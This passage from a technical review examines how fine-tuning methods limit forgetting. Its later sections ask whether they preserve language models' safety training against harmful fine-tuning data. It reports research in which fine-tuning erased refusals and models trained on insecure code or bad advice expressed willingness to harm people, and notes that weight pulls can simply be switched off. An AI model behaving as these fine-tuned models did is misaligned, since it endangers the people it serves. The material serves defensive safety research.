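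Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, apply this reasoning to a single training step. If L is the loss on the current batch of new data and η the learning rate, they prove that the loss on old data rises by at most

C₁η√L + C₂η²L

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. A gradient step moves the weights by η times the length of the gradient, which limits how far any old log-probability can change. The gradient's length is in turn limited by the error in the model's predicted probabilities, which is at most proportional to √L.

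The proof assumes plain gradient descent, bounded inputs and weights, and a smooth network. Prashant and colleagues do not claim the bound is tight. In a network with billions of weights, the constants could be so large that the bound permits severe forgetting, so it does not help in choosing λ.

Some measurements link distance to forgetting. The fine-tuning method in *RAFT* (2026) preserved the general abilities of SmolLM3-3B, a small language model, better than standard fine-tuning did. It also kept the weights closer to the original ones, with an average relative distance of 0.0458 instead of 0.0524. This is only a correlation between two training methods, and the paper notes that distance is not the only factor.

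Luo and colleagues provide stronger evidence from repeating their artificial-grammar experiment at three learning rates. The model's representations of the deleted rules decayed after very different numbers of steps, but when the weights had drifted about the same distance. Most of this late drift was random noise, which spreads over many directions, so its total length is a fair measure of the damage it does. But the updates that teach a model something new are spread much less evenly.

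### Equal distances, unequal effects

Distance in weight space can be misleading, as in a network that multiplies its input x by one weight, a, and then by another, b. With a = 100 and b = 0.01, the output equals x.

| Change to the weights | Distance moved | New output |
|---|---|---|
| a from 100 to 1, b from 0.01 to 1 | 99 | x |
| a from 100 to 100.01 | 0.01 | 1.0001x |
| b from 0.01 to 0 | 0.01 | 0 |

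Suppose a model computes abx, where x is the input and the weights a and b are both 1. Changing a to 100 and b to 0.01 moves the weights by about 99 but leaves the function unchanged. Moving b by a further 0.01, to 0, makes the output zero for every input. Likewise, multiplying one matrix by 10 and dividing the next by 10 leaves the function unchanged if there is no operation between them, or only a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones alone. The two matrices that LoRA trains can be rescaled in this way, so the distance each has moved is a poor guide to how far their product has changed.

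Movement that leaves the outputs unchanged is less of a problem in practice. The loss is flat in those directions, so plain gradient descent never pushes the weights along them. Adam's rescaling can, but a pull that undoes such movement does no harm. The sensitive directions are the main difficulty, because a uniform pull treats a and b alike.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, found a direction of this kind in a real language model. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on new facts about either invented people or real products, and its recall of facts it had known before collapsed. They then subtracted the strongest pattern (the top singular direction) in each weight matrix's total change, which largely reversed the collapse. Subtracting a random pattern of the same size had no effect on recall.

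The comparison shows that two edits of equal length can have very different effects. Distance from the original weights may still matter, because the edits also change that distance differently. Removing the strongest pattern brings the model closer to those weights, while subtracting a random pattern takes it slightly further away because the pattern is almost at right angles to the update.

Palit and colleagues explain the collapse with a simplified model of memory. New facts arrive in similar sentences and have answers from a limited set, so learning them shifts the representations of all facts in the same direction, toward the new answers. The old facts remain stored but become hard to retrieve. When the facts were about invented people, whose names give no clue to the answers, training partly reversed the shift once the model had learned each new fact individually. Recall of the old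 facts then recovered without further training on them, but later began a slower, more lasting decline. When the facts were about real products, the shift stayed useful because the type of product is a clue to the manufacturer, and recall recovered only after the researchers removed the shift.

Decoupled prior weight decay shrinks every pattern in the drift by the same fraction, so the harmful pattern stays the largest. The new data also support that pattern most strongly at the start, when the collapse happens. A uniform pull is therefore poorly suited to this kind of forgetting. Removing the pattern after training also made the model forget some new facts, but once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited version remembered more old facts than the unedited version had when it scored the same on new facts.

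### What predicts forgetting?

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting regardless of the training method. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on fixed example answers, with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. They trained dozens of versions of a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions and tool use. When the two methods scored similarly on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved the old abilities much better.

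The best predictor was KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For original probabilities p and new probabilities q, it is

KL = Σ p ln(p/q)

summed over the possible outputs. Suppose two answers are both correct, and the original model gives each a probability of 0.5. If fine-tuning changes the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.02. If it changes them to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.51, although the model is just as accurate.

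Shenfeld and colleagues compared KL divergence with other measures on a small image network, which they could train to completion many times. They pretrained it on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so many sets of output probabilities solved the task. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing. The table gives R², the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted curve accounts for.

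| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, original to new | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, new to original | 0.93 |
| Total variation between outputs | 0.80 |
| Fisher-weighted L2 distance between weights | 0.58 |
| Spectral norm of the weight change | 0.58 |
| L2 distance between internal activations | 0.55 |
| L1 distance between weights | 0.34 |

The table has no row for the plain L2 distance, which prior weight decay penalises. The other three weight measures all did poorly, even the one that scaled each weight's contribution by its importance to the old task. Large changes in the weights sometimes caused no forgetting, and small ones sometimes caused a lot.

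The researchers measured KL divergence on inputs from the new task, so the measurement needs no old data. To test whether this divergence does more than correlate with forgetting, they worked out which correct labels would change the network's output probabilities least. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

The relationship between KL divergence and forgetting is weaker in language models, where Shenfeld and colleagues report an R² of 0.71. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets, which corresponds to an R² of 0.27, and more divergence did not always mean more forgetting. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), models with 7 and 8 billion weights forgot more as divergence rose on one training set. On a set of biomedical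 questions, the correlation between divergence and lost instruction-following was often negative, though each correlation rests on only six results. KL divergence is probably a better guide to forgetting than distance in weight space, but it does not predict forgetting in every case.

Direct measurements of distance in language models have also given mixed results. In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) compared Adam with Muon, a newer optimiser whose updates have nearly equal strength in every singular direction. They fine-tuned Llama 2-7B on mathematics and measured forgetting with five commonsense reasoning tests, on which the original model averaged 63.5.

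| Training | Mathematics | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, Adam | 61.7 | 56.8 |
| All weights, Muon | 57.4 | 55.4 |
| LoRA, Adam | 59.6 | 57.7 |
| LoRA, Muon | 59.6 | 56.9 |

When all the weights were trained on mathematics or programming, Muon moved them 5.6 to 7.4 times as far as Adam, and the model forgot more. With LoRA, Muon moved the weights only 0.2 to 0.8 times as far, yet the model still forgot 0.8 points more at the same mathematics score. That gap is small for an average over three seeds, and the distances are cosine distances, which ignore changes in the weights' length. Even so, a sixfold difference in distance came with only 1.4 points of extra forgetting when all the weights were trained, and with LoRA the model that moved less forgot more.

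### Behaviour changes before representations do

Distance also matters differently at different stages of training. Luo and colleagues' models stopped producing the deleted rules long before they lost the representations, and the way training steps add up explains why. Adam moves each weight by roughly η per step. If the gradient keeps pointing the same way, a weight moves ηt in t steps, so the time needed to move a given distance is proportional to 1/η. If the gradient is mostly noise, the steps partly cancel and the typical movement is only η√t, so the time needed is proportional to 1/η². At the three learning rates tested, the time taken to suppress the behaviour fit the first pattern, and the time taken to lose the representations fit the second.

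Decoupled decay toward the earlier model removes a fraction ηλ of the drift at each step. A steady push of η per step can therefore move a weight no further than 1/λ, while random steps of the same size level off at a typical drift of √(η/(2λ)). With η = 0.0001 and λ = 1, these limits are 1 and 0.007, so the pull limits random drift about 140 times as tightly as steady drift. This would explain why the pull in Luo and colleagues' experiments protected representations but not behaviour.

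The pull is also slow, taking about 1/(ηλ) steps to act. That is 10,000 steps at these settings, whereas the bilingual model in the same study stopped producing French in under 100. Acting within 100 steps at this learning rate would require λ = 100, which would also hold back learning of the new task. A pull that runs throughout training therefore has most of its effect late, and a developer could probably switch it on after the model has learned the new task and lose little. Much of the benefit is that the old ability stays easier to recover, which tests of the model's outputs would not show. In the grammar experiment, most of the deleted rules were much quicker to relearn than to learn from scratch, until the representations decayed.

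### Limiting outputs instead of weights

A KL penalty adds the divergence between the old and new models' outputs to the loss. For a small change Δ in the weights, this divergence is roughly ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the Fisher information matrix. It is also a kind of distance, but it scales each direction by how much moving that way changes the outputs. In the two-weight network, a penalty on the squared change in output would be 100 million times larger for the harmful change to b than for the equally large change to a.

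Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, apply the penalty to inputs from the new task while training Qwen models with LoRA. They report that some penalty strengths greatly reduce forgetting without slowing learning of the new task. However, the penalty opposes the change the developer wants on these inputs, and it does not directly limit how the model's behaviour changes on other inputs.

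Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, avoid this conflict by applying the KL penalty to text similar to the pretraining data. They pretrained a model with 205 million weights on 30 billion tokens of general text, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. The KL penalty gave the least forgetting of the methods they compared, and it worked as well with text generated by the model itself as with the real pretraining text. Ordinary replay was only slightly worse.

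Marek and colleagues gave an instruction-tuned Llama model with 1 billion weights only the marker that opens a document, and it wrote medical abstracts, a history of Cinderella and computer code. They then fine-tuned it on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. A KL penalty on the self-generated text almost completely prevented losses on three tests of science and general knowledge. Ordinary replay of another model's pretraining text caused more forgetting than no replay, perhaps because the model had to learn that unfamiliar text as well.

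Self-generated replay works because it is a noisy KL penalty. The KL divergence from the old model to the new one is the average of ln p_old(x) − ln p_new(x) over texts x written by the old model. Fine-tuning cannot change the first term, so lowering the usual next-token loss on these texts lowers the divergence by the same amount.

Unlike most weight pulls, replay can also improve performance on the new task. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained models with 150 million weights on 4 million tokens of specialised data. Mixing in general web text lowered the new task's loss as much as using up to 1.87 times as much specialised data would. With 8-billion-weight Llama models, replay raised success at web navigation by up to 4.5% and accuracy on questions in Basque by 2%.

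Reinforcement learning needs replay too, despite its advantage over supervised training. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, saved the successful answers from reinforcement learning runs and trained fresh copies of each model on them. They measured forgetting as the gap between a model's best success rate on each problem and its final rate. For a Llama model learning to program, the gap was 12.4 points when the answers came in their original order and 4.3 when the researchers shuffled them. Shuffling is impossible during a live run because the later answers do not exist yet, but earlier successes can be replayed. In all six combinations of model and task, replay reduced forgetting, by 0.8 to 6.9 points, and raised the share of problems the model could solve within 64 attempts. However, success on a single attempt fell in three of the six.

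How much replay preserves depends on the training objective. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which an old and a new behaviour compete for probability. If 10% of the supervised examples show the old behaviour, the ideal solution gives it a probability of 10%. Reinforcement learning with a suitable KL penalty can retain the old behaviour without replay. Adding replay then only prevents small batches from containing no old examples by chance.

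No penalty can help if the model has no room for the new material, because keeping the weights near the anchor doesn't create room. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned two 6-million-weight models on Spanish. The one pretrained on 20 tokens per weight improved without getting worse at English. The one pretrained on 17,000 tokens per weight was nearly full and could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English.

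### Smaller steps when the loss is high

Prashant and colleagues use their bound to design FINCH, a training method that limits forgetting through the learning rate alone. To keep η√L constant, FINCH sets the learning rate in proportion to 1/√L, up to a fixed maximum. A batch with a loss of 4 gets half the learning rate of a batch with a loss of 1. In practice, FINCH uses a running average of the loss, so one unusual batch barely changes the learning rate.

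The other methods in the comparison included an L2 pull toward the pretrained weights, which used no old data and so was presumably plain prior weight decay. The models had to learn facts about invented authors. The table also gives their average change on four general tests.

| Method | Qwen3-4B, new facts | Qwen3-4B, general change | Llama-3-8B, new facts | Llama-3-8B, general change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
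| Plain fine-tuning | 83.5 | −9.6 | 83.3 | −9.0 |
| Low learning rate | 65.8 | −1.5 | 69.5 | −1.4 |
| LoRA | 82.3 | −7.4 | 82.0 | −5.3 |
| Pull toward pretrained weights | 83.5 | −5.4 | 82.8 | −6.4 |
| FINCH | 83.3 | +0.1 | 84.3 | −1.2 |

Prior weight decay removed 44% of the forgetting on Qwen and 29% on Llama, with almost no drop in performance on the new task. This is one of the better results for the method in a modern language model, but FINCH removed nearly all of the forgetting. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model picks true answers over common misconceptions, Qwen lost 13.9 points with plain fine-tuning, 12.0 with prior weight decay and 2.6 with FINCH.

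The comparison may understate how much the pull can preserve, because Prashant and colleagues chose each baseline's settings by its score on the new task, which favours a weak pull. A stronger pull might have scored a point or two lower on the new facts but preserved much more.

Training at the low learning rate may also have stopped too early. Marek and colleagues found that once the rate is low, halving it again doubles the number of steps needed to reach the same loss without further reducing forgetting. They also found that replay permits a high learning rate without much forgetting, so a shorter run offsets part of the extra computation replay needs.

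### What each method costs

The methods differ more in computation than in their need for old data. A KL penalty adds a forward pass through the original model, so a step of full fine-tuning takes about 1.33 times as much computation. Riemer and colleagues put it at 1.5 because they count the backward pass as taking the same amount of computation as the forward pass.

With LoRA, a KL penalty needs no second copy of the weights, because switching off the added matrices recovers the original model. Almost the whole network still has to run twice, because the two models' activations differ after the first layer that LoRA changes. Riemer and colleagues, however, expect little extra computation in this case too.

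The table assumes one replayed example of equal length for each new example. The figures for prior weight decay and Mixout come from the image and BERT experiments described earlier.

| Method | Old data needed | Extra memory in full fine-tuning | Computation or time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior weight decay | None | One copy of the weights | Under 1% more |
| Mixout | None | One copy of the weights | About 1.3 times |
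| KL penalty on new-task inputs | None | One copy of the weights | About 1.3 times |
| Replay | Old or similar text | None | 2 times |
| KL penalty on self-generated text | None | One copy of the weights | About 2.3 times, plus generation |
| Loss-adaptive learning rate | None | None | Almost unchanged |

Using less replay adds fewer training steps. If a tenth of all training steps use old text, the run needs 1/(1 − 0.1), or about 1.11, times as many steps as a run without replay to cover the same new text.

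### What a weight pull can still add

Weight pulls add little overhead and need no old data, but other methods share these advantages. A KL penalty on new-task inputs also needs no old data, and adjusting the learning rate adds even less overhead because it doesn't require a copy of the anchor.

A better argument is that a weight pull covers abilities that no one has data for. A KL penalty or replay directly protects only what appears in the text the developer supplies, and self-generated text may rarely include a skill that the model seldom uses unprompted. A pull limits drift in every direction, including directions that affect only such skills. This is crude but well suited to stopping the slow build-up of noise that eroded the representations in Luo and colleagues' long runs.

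Weight pulls also combine easily with other methods, since they change only the weight update. Chen and colleagues reduced forgetting slightly further by adding elastic weight consolidation to MoFO. Riemer and colleagues combined a KL penalty with replay of open web text and report that this almost eliminated forgetting, but they did not add a weight pull. A pull is most likely to help in a long run at a high learning rate, where replay keeps the tested abilities intact while noise accumulates in directions that the replayed text does not cover.

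## Do these methods preserve safety training?

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, usually after pretraining and with far less data. Later fine-tuning can erase this behaviour because it changes the weights that refusal depends on. Researchers usually measure the damage by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model complies with.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can be enough to weaken safety training. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, trained Llama 2-7B to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on 5,000 school mathematics problems, after which its attack success rate was 66.0%. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026), Mistral and Llama models learned coding, German summarisation and science questions one after another, and both became less safe across six orderings of the tasks.

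Alssum and colleagues treat the loss of safety training during fine-tuning as catastrophic forgetting, with safety as the old task and the user's data as the new one. This description fits well when the data are harmless. If the data include harmful answers, they also contradict the safety training directly, and prior weight decay protects an old task least where the two tasks conflict.

Mixout and prior weight decay can preserve refusals only if they pull the weights toward the safety-trained model. A pretrained checkpoint comes from before the safety training, so pulling the weights toward it would help undo that training.

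### Weight pulls on harmless data

Alssum and colleagues tested elastic weight consolidation, which pulls weights back more strongly the more they mattered to the safety training. They compared it with two methods that don't constrain the weights directly. Learning without Forgetting keeps the model's last internal state close to the old model's on the new data. Dark Experience Replay mixes in stored safety prompts and trains the model to match the old model's raw outputs on them. The table gives attack success rates and scores on the new task.

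| Training | Mathematics: attacks | Score | Film reviews: attacks | Score | Coding: attacks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8 | 6.2% | 95.4 | 46.4% | 20.7 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8% | 23.8 | 1.6% | 92.2 | 8.7% | 8.5 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7% | 20.4 | 2.1% | 94.5 | 4.3% | 18.9 |
| Dark Experience Replay | 0.5% | 22.0 | 0.7% | 94.4 | 0.5% | 18.9 |

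Pulling the weights back toward the earlier model prevented less than half of the safety damage caused by fine-tuning on mathematics. It prevented most of the damage caused by fine-tuning on coding, but the model's coding score was less than half what plain fine-tuning achieved. Replay preserved safety much better, and no task score fell by three points or more.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned three models with LoRA on general instructions, mathematics, medicine and reading comprehension in turn. These are the models' attack success rates, averaged over the stages of training.

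| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| KL penalty | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| Random subset of the examples | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Examples with mid-sized gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

Elastic weight consolidation halved the attack success rate on Qwen2.5 but barely changed it on the other two models, where training on a random subset of the data did better. On HarmBench, a more varied set of attacks, the Llama model was slightly less safe with elastic weight consolidation than without it (31.0% against 27.8%). Leaving out the training examples with the largest gradients worked best. Many of these examples had one-word answers where the model would have written a paragraph, so some of the loss of safety seems to come from forcing the model to change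 its answer format.

Bach and colleagues describe safety as a basin in weight space. Earlier researchers had added random changes of increasing size to a safe model's weights and found that refusals persisted up to a certain distance, then collapsed abruptly. This seems to support limiting drift, though the edge of the basin may be much closer in the direction of fine-tuning than in random directions.

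### Lisa: a pull combined with safety data

The closest direct test of a plain pull comes from Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lisa*. They had in mind a company that fine-tunes its model on data uploaded by customers, some of which may be harmful. Their method, Lisa, alternates between the company's safety data and the customer's data. Let f be the loss on the safety data and h the loss on the customer's data. Each cycle has two phases:

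1. Starting from wₜ, minimise f(w) + (ρ/2)‖w − wₜ‖² to get w̃ₜ₊₁.
2. Starting from w̃ₜ₊₁, minimise h(w) + (ρ/2)‖w − w̃ₜ₊₁‖² to get wₜ₊₁.

By default, the first phase lasts 100 steps, the second lasts 900, and ρ is 1. The added penalty, called a proximal term, is the one used in prior weight decay, with ρ in place of λ, except that the anchor is the last checkpoint from the other phase and so moves every cycle. The penalty limits how far the weights can move in each phase, but only the safety data keep the model from drifting away from safe behaviour over many cycles.

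Huang and colleagues gave Llama 2-7B some safety training, then fine-tuned it on film reviews, replacing between 0 and 30% of the examples with harmful ones. The harmful score is the share of answers to unseen malicious instructions that a moderation model flags as unsafe. The figures in the table are averages over five proportions of harmful data.

| Training | Harmful score | Film-review accuracy |
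|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 48.3 | 95.3% |
| Alternation without the pull | 46.1 | 95.2% |
| Pull without safety data | 32.5 | 87.0% |
| Lisa (both) | 39.6 | 94.8% |

Alternation alone barely helped, and adding the pull lowered the harmful score by another 6.5 points with almost no loss of accuracy. With 10% harmful data, strengthening the pull by raising ρ from 0 to 10 lowered the harmful score from 49.0 to 36.3, while accuracy fell only from 95.4% to 94.5%.

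Huang and colleagues say the pull without safety data holds the model near its starting point, which makes it close to ordinary prior weight decay. It gave the lowest harmful score of all, slightly below the starting model's 33.9, but lowered accuracy by eight points. On school mathematics, the model with this pull stayed as safe as before because it learned almost nothing. It scored 4.2%, about the same as a model trained only on safety data (4.3%), while Lisa scored 14% in one reported experiment and 18% in another, and plain fine-tuning scored 22%.

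The pull toward the earlier weights was strong because it was part of the loss, where Adam rescales it, and because the film-review runs lasted about 20,000 steps. A weaker pull might have struck a better balance, but Huang and colleagues report results at different strengths only for the full method.

Another result in the same paper makes it harder to draw conclusions about a fixed anchor. Huang and colleagues describe their elastic weight consolidation baseline as an equal pull on all weights toward the safety-trained model, which is nearly the same as the pull without safety data. Yet the baseline's accuracy averaged 18.2% and its harmful score was 42.9, compared with 87.0% and 32.5 for the pull without safety data. The two methods must have differed in strength or in some detail of the code.

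Alssum and colleagues later retested Lisa on Llama 2-7B with 10% harmful data. Plain fine-tuning gave attack success rates of 77% to 87% on their three tasks, and Lisa reduced them to between 1% and 7%. But with Lisa, the model also refused 8.5% to 23.5% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with about 1% after plain fine-tuning. Alssum and colleagues think the safety data probably caused this, since replay had a similar effect.

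Lisa did less well on other models. On Mistral-7B its attack success rate was 19.5%, against 7.1% for Dark Experience Replay. On Gemma-2B the rate was only 0.6%, but the mathematics score fell from 30.4 to 21.0, against 32.6 with replay. The retest did not include a version of Lisa without the pull, so the original experiment is still the only evidence that the pull itself helps.

### Defences against emergent misalignment

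In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. Researchers first demonstrated this in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then expressed a willingness to harm people in its answers to unrelated questions.

*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) notes that forgetting may partly explain emergent misalignment, since harmless data can produce a weaker form of it. But other researchers have found specific directions in a model's internal activity that increase or reduce the bad behaviour, so fine-tuning may also be strengthening something already in the model.

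Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine and security, and tested four defences:

- a KL penalty, which acts on the model's outputs
- LDIFS, which penalises changes in its internal activity
- SafeLoRA, which acts on the weights
- interleaving, which mixes in 5% harmless examples

After fine-tuning, SafeLoRA projects some of the LoRA updates onto directions derived from the difference between the base model and its safety-trained version. Unlike mixout and prior weight decay, it does not pull the weights toward an earlier model.

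The next table gives the average reduction in misaligned answers to general questions, along with scores on two harmless tasks. The tasks were arithmetic with the symbols swapped, so that "+" might mean "multiply", and answering questions in Faroese.

| Defence | Misalignment removed | Swapped arithmetic | Faroese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 34.0 | 41.6 |
| KL penalty | 91.5% | 0.3 | 44.6 |
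| Interleaving | 87.1% | 34.4 | 43.9 |
| SafeLoRA | 45% | 31.8 | 43.8 |
| LDIFS | 2% | 34.0 | 39.5 |

(The harmless-task scores for LDIFS come from a setting ten times weaker than the one used against misalignment.)

The KL penalty removed the most misalignment, but it also stopped the model from learning the swapped arithmetic, which required very different outputs from the original model's. A penalty a tenth as strong still removed 73% of the misalignment caused by the code data, and the model learned to write insecure code as well as it did without a penalty. Interleaving did not hurt either harmless task. Its main drawback was that, after training on the security data, the share of incoherent answers to general questions rose from 19% to 26%.

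Pulling weights back toward an earlier model can guard against damage that nobody foresaw, and experts in a survey described in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* failed to predict emergent misalignment. But the method may be badly suited to this problem. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues compared generally misaligned models with models that a KL penalty had kept misaligned only in the training domain. The generally misaligned models had a lower training loss, even after allowing for the size of the weight change.

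General misalignment therefore requires moving the weights a shorter distance than narrow misalignment does. A penalty on distance would tend to favour general misalignment, unless the penalty were strong enough to prevent the model from learning either.

### Does stopping early work as well?

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found that a shorter fine-tuning run often avoids misalignment. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, separately, on secure code for comparison. They counted a model as misaligned only if the insecure version scored significantly worse than the secure version on 240 prompts about topics such as deception and violence. Only two of the models became misaligned with both random seeds, and each had more than 200 billion weights.

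In the seven runs that produced misalignment, the last checkpoint before it appeared had already reached 93% of the task gain on average, and at least 90% in five of them. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1 had reached 93% by step 8 of 40. For GPT-4o, whose intermediate checkpoints are not available to customers, cutting the learning rate to 3% of the default removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

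These figures are probably a little optimistic. A checkpoint counted as safe if its misalignment was not statistically significant, which is weaker evidence than showing there was none. The same test was also used both to select the checkpoint and to judge whether it was safe.

Stopping early also failed on bad medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, on average after making only 39% of the task gain, and no run could keep 90% of the gain without misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment usually grew as training loss fell. They tried several learning-rate schedules on risky financial advice, and none gave a meaningfully better trade-off. Early stopping seems to work when a model learns the task first and generalises from it later, as with insecure code. Harmful advice is closer to general bad behaviour,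 so the model learns both together.

Surface features of the data can also affect these results. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that differences in response length largely explained why misaligned models seemed to recover after a handful of good examples.

None of these experiments included a weight pull. In theory, a pull is most likely to beat early stopping in a case like insecure code. If the misalignment grows in directions that barely reduce the task loss further, a pull could limit movement in those directions while the model finishes learning the task. With medical advice, the new data push the model toward general misalignment from the start, so a pull weak enough to allow learning would probably allow the misalignment too.

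The pull would also have to be far stronger than usual. In a 40-step LoRA run at a learning rate of 0.0001, decoupled decay would need a λ of nearly 90 to halve an early update. Even that might not preserve refusals, because refusals are behaviour, and the pull did not protect behaviour in Luo and colleagues' experiments.

Early stopping is worth trying first because it takes less compute. A developer needs safety tests to choose either the stopping point or λ, but can test many stopping points from a single training run, whereas each value of λ needs its own run.

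### What an anchor cannot do

A pull can only preserve the safety that the anchor already has. Huang and colleagues' safety-trained model gave harmful answers to about 34% of malicious instructions before any fine-tuning, so returning to it exactly would restore that rate. The much lower rates in the retest may be largely due to better initial safety training, although the two groups also used different tests. A pull also preserves the anchor's faults. If a safety-trained model refuses too many harmless requests, the pull will work against fine-tuning meant to make it more helpful.

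Whoever runs the fine-tuning can also switch the pull off. Lisa assumes that a company controls the training and the customer supplies only data. Someone who downloads an open model can set λ to zero, and the pull leaves nothing in the finished weights to prevent this. Turner, Soligo and colleagues used a KL penalty instead of a weight pull to train a model that behaved badly only in the domain it was fine-tuned on. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the model quickly began to behave badly in general.
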